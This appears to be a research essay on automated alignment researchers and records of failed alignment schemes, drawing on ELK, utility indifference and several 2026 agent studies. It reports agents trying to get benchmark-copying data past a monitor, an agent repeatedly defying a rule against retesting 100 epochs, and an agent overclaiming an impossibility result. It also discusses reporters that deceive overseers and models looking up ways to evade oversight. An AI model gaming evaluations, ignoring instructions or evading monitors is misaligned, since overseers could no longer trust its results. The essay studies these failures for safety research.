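The LessWrong wiki's page on corrigibility was edited in March 2025, about six months before the commenter posted the example of Bob and Tower Bridge. The page begins by defining the term and a stronger version, in which an AI would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. That is a good introduction to what corrigibility means, but the commenter needed to find out whether anyone had already tried the idea, and Abram told them where to look.

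## Can automated researchers use the record?

An AI system with a good index could do for other people what Abram did for the inventor of Bob's transmitter, ideally before they post anything. It would have to find the earlier scheme, which may have a different name, and then work out whether the known counterexample still defeats the new version. If it doesn't, somebody has to look for a new counterexample, and the system might do that too. A system that is good at one of these tasks won't necessarily be good at the others.

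### What automated researchers do now

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build alignment research agents and had them try to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score from a separate evaluator and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten kinds, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

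Before each run, four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry covers one method, including how to reproduce it and when it would or would not help. Five research agents then work in parallel and post their results and code to a shared forum. Every attempt starts in a fresh session, where the agent's only information about its own earlier attempts comes from a memory file.

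The survey and the forum seem to help. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% without it. Without internet access, they closed 29.4% with a survey prepared in advance and 20.7% with no survey. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than these differences.

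The agents stayed close to the published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In another experiment, five agents each started from a different human idea, but within about 20 methods their search was no more varied than if they had all started from the same one.

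The agents also kept failing in the same way. In two week-long runs on larger models, the evaluator rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. This was the reason for 69 of 73 rejections in one run and at least part of the reason for 84 of 90 in the other. The agents may have had good reason to work near the limit, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe, and the best accepted methods only just passed this check. The repeated failures therefore don't show that the agents ignored earlier rejections.

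These agents got a score after every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. It gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Those papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had to design a detector that warns when a model's data no longer resemble the data the model was built for. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals.

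An agent like this would contribute poorly to a record of failures. From six failed experiments, it would have recorded something close to an impossibility theorem. A later agent that trusted the entry would skip a question that Nguyen and his colleagues had written a paper to answer. Some systems already leave such decisions to a model. *EvoScientist* (2026), for example, prompts a model to read a report on some experiments and decide whether to record the proposal as a failed direction.

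### Finding the earlier scheme

Searching the literature is probably the easiest of the three tasks for current agents. Both authors who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by the literature reviews. Less of this reading appeared in the finished papers, which cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the human versions. Nguyen also thought his agent's paper largely repeated earlier work.

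Neither study tested whether an agent can find a published counterexample to a particular scheme. This may be harder than finding papers on sycophancy, which usually contain that word, because the inventor of Bob's transmitter had no reason to search for "utility indifference". An agent could search with several descriptions of the idea and compare the results, but it would still have to recognise that a formula about expected utilities and a device that adjusts Bob's pay are the same idea.

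How much of the record should an agent have in front of it? *LabBook* (2026) compared several kinds of memory for agents that improve programs over 30 rounds. The best kind combined a short running summary with a way to look up the exact details of any past attempt. These are the final scores on two of its nine tasks:

| Memory | Geometry problem | Delivery routes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and look-up | 0.945 | 0.994 |
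| Every past attempt in the prompt | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Summary only | about 0.633 | 0.667 |

For counterexamples, this suggests a short index that links to the original documents. A list of one-line verdicts would be much less useful, and pasting the whole ELK report into every prompt might work less well. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also found some benefit from structure. Its full system solved nine of ten mathematical tasks and part of the tenth, while a version with a flat notebook of facts solved eight.

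Someone should also read what the system stores. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that saved the first line of every report to its memory. That line was always the same boilerplate, so the memory held no useful information until the agent began saving a different line.

### Recognising that an old failure applies

Records of failure work best for software bugs. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied agents that enter data-science competitions by developing many versions of a program in parallel. An agent working on one version couldn't see the errors found in another, so the agents kept fixing the same bugs. Au and colleagues added a shared list of calls that crash and replacements that work. For one type of agent, the share of bug encounters that were repeats fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the number of gold-medal results rose from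 22 to 38 out of 90. (They also added a rule to abandon any version that ran out of time, so the list may not deserve all the credit.)

An agent hardly has to judge whether an entry about a crashing call applies, because the call will crash again in the same software. Judgment matters more when the circumstances can change. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran agents for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. In one system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed because the model overfitted. The agent's instructions included this result and told it not to test 100 epochs again. The agent did so at least six times, arguing that the context had changed.

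Chandran and colleagues treat this as rationalisation, and it probably was. But a change of context can be a good reason to try something again. The note recorded a result and a prohibition but not the conditions under which 100 epochs is too many, so neither the agent nor a person reading its log could check whether the excuse was valid.

Agents can also record the wrong cause. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents play visual puzzles that become unwinnable if the player runs out of free holes. None of the 126 retries of failed levels succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents with their full history returned to the dead end at least as often as agents without it. In their 24 summaries of what went wrong, the agents always blamed execution or missing observations, such as a click that didn't register, and never mentioned the holes.

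*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent both problems. After a failed attempt, a separate curator agent reads the code and output and fills in a form. It records whether the failure is local, general or limited to certain conditions, how well established it is, and what to do next. One of the options is "overclaimed", which would have suited the paper on the impossible detector. Before its next experiment, a research agent must adopt or reject each record and explain why.

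Wang first tested this on 38 scientific programming tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 |
| Fresh attempt with no record | 12 |
| Fresh attempt with one record | 14 |
| Three rounds with the raw code and errors | 17 |
| One more attempt, with a record of those three rounds | 18 |

The gains are small, and the last method's one-task lead could come from the extra attempt. The records also saved little work. A record is much shorter than the raw code and errors, but writing one takes effort. The method with one record used about 53,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task in total, against 56,000 for three raw rounds, and the last method used about 101,000. Wang acknowledges this extra effort and expects it to be worthwhile when people or agents use a record more than once.

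The results on mathematical physics were more impressive. Agents compiled 58 records while testing numerical methods on a pair of wave equations and some simpler related equations. Other agents then worked on three new questions about the same pair. They answered none without the records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. The same collection of records also helped on a different pair of equations, where agents solved two of four tasks with it and none without it.

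In one of these runs, an assumption behind a record's advice no longer held. The record gave a safe amount of artificial smoothing for simulations of smooth waves, but the new problem had a steep front, for which that amount was too weak by a factor of about 10 trillion. The agent rejected the advice and chose an amount that worked. However, another record already described the failure on steep fronts, and the agent noted that the earlier test had used exactly the same starting front, so its task was closer to looking up an answer than to judging an unfamiliar case.

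A failure can also be real but too narrow to justify avoiding a method. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the researcher with the best human idea for deception decided against preference optimisation because of a published case where it had backfired. In that case, a model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after training on a small set of pairs. The automated researchers used preference optimisation for nearly all their work on power seeking, and switched to it on two other kinds of misbehaviour when it performed better. The published failure may still be accurate, since it involved a different problem and different models. But an entry that said only "preference optimisation backfires on small datasets" would have steered the agents away from methods that worked.

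### One entry from the ELK report

The penalty on computation time is a good test of what an entry needs, because Christiano and colleagues never considered it fully defeated. An entry might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scheme | Train a reporter on questions that people can label, and penalise it for the computation it uses |
| Test case | An enormous predictor, and people who reason with a much smaller model of the world |
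| Bad reporter | A human simulator that does the best possible inference in the human's model |
| Assumptions | Reading the answer off the predictor takes a lot of computation, and the training scenes need only easy inference in the human's model |
| Status | Left open in 2021. Training scenes that are slow for a simulator but quick for an honest reporter would escape |

Suppose somebody proposes limiting the reporter to a few layers of a neural network. The proposal doesn't refer to time, but it also favors whichever reporter needs less computation. Both assumptions still hold, so the counterexample applies.

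Another proposal keeps the time penalty but adds training scenes in which a person would need a very long calculation to work out what happened, while the predictor already has the result. This breaks the second assumption, so the counterexample no longer applies, though the scheme may still fail for other reasons. The system should report that this objection fails and check the next entry.

With only the first three fields, a system would probably reject both proposals. With all five, it would still have to judge whether an honest reporter can handle the new scenes quickly. Scenes with encrypted messages, for example, may be too hard for both reporters.

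Simpler records may be enough for some purposes. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) found that notes on what worked, what didn't and what to try next did about as well as more elaborate ones, which sometimes made the agent's summaries rigid or noisy. But its agents were improving prompts and could measure every new version, so the next score could reveal a misleading note. Nobody can score a reporter on the scenes that fool people, so an ELK entry has to state the conditions.

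Pairs like these two proposals would also make a good test. For each defeated scheme, researchers could write one variant that only rewords it and another that breaks an assumption the counterexample depends on. A system that always answers "defeated" would get half right. The variants would have to be new, because the ELK report and its comments may be in a model's training data.

### Constructing a new counterexample

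*Can Language Models Falsify?* (February 2025) was an early attempt to measure this ability in programming. It tested whether models could find an input that exposed the error in programs that had failed on Codeforces, a competition site. The models often couldn't, even with a correct program to guide them. Several generations of models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

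The format of the test is still useful because the answers are easy to check. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but starts with 0 as the largest found so far. Given −3 and −1, it returns 0 instead of −1. Anyone can confirm the error by running the program, without having to trust whoever suggested the input. A formal mathematical proof has the same advantage, since software can check each step.

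Some counterexamples to alignment schemes are almost as easy to check. If a system claimed that a new version of utility indifference gives the agent a reason to press its own button, the system could write down a small decision problem, and a program could calculate what the agent prefers. A proposed counterexample to an ELK strategy is much harder to assess, because somebody has to decide whether the imagined predictor is plausible, whether training could produce the bad reporter, and whether the story is consistent. Christiano's first story about imitative generalisation, for example, was inconsistent. *Can Language Models Falsify?* leaves claims stated only in ordinary language to future work.

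In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for the whole field. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and he suggests doing a lot of it first, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. On this view, automated researchers should start with counterexamples like those to utility indifference and leave ones like ARC's until later.

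*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if no AI sabotages the research, work that is hard to check may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't aligned. A missed counterexample would be an error of this kind. A false counterexample would do less damage. But if researchers use a worst-case standard, which treats a story of how a scheme fails as plausible until someone refutes it, a system that produces thousands of plausible stories could lead them to reject a good scheme.

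There is some evidence that agents can find flaws in alignment methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best method against deception came with an explanation of why a simpler one would fail. When a prompt contained pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a welcome answer, a small model gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The simpler method would train the model to ignore the added text, but the agent pointed out that the model could then learn to ignore *all* added text, including harmless instructions about format. The agent instead used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true.

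This is a small counterexample to an alignment method, with a patch. It isn't clear whether the agent foresaw the problem. It wrote the explanation before training this version, but may have already seen earlier versions lose points for following instructions badly.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewers also found real flaws, this time in open-ended work. One objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show there is nothing to find, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a new approach.

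However, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it was detecting poor work or would have rejected anything. Testing an automated breaker on the public record has the same problem, because a breaker that objected to every scheme would be right about nearly all of them.

### Should AI systems read the record?

Because the record is public, much of it probably ends up in the training data of new models. One worry is that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people will become more likely to deceive people. Another is that a model already disposed to escape oversight will be able to look up each scheme's weaknesses.

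The first worry applies to some counterexamples more than others. Training can turn a reporter into a human simulator even if the reporter has never read about human simulators. An obfuscated argument is more like a tactic, which a debater could learn from a description. But the human debaters in the 2020 trials came up with it themselves, and training AI systems to win debates rewards any tactic that works, so removing the description might only delay when AI debaters discover it.

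Researchers could measure the effect by training two models on the same data, with and without these documents. The effect might depend heavily on the type of document. ARC's reports are about reporters that minimise a penalty, and most contain no AI character with motives that a model could imitate, so a result based on stories about scheming robots might not carry over to these reports.

Chen and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the second worry. Their agents knew which public benchmarks the evaluator would use, but not its questions. In ten of the 1,601 attempts, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the monitor. One planned to stress that its examples were generic. None of the ten attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, but they show that agents will use what they know about a published test to try to cheat on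 it.

Developers can keep the questions in a test secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their final one. Keeping the reasons for a scheme's failure secret would do more harm, because other researchers would repeat the mistake. A compromise would be to leave the record out of the training data and let research agents look it up when they need it. Agents should still benefit from the record this way, since those that benefited from records in the studies by Wang and Au and colleagues read them in their prompts. This would help with the worry about imitation, but not with a model that tries to evade oversight and can search the web.
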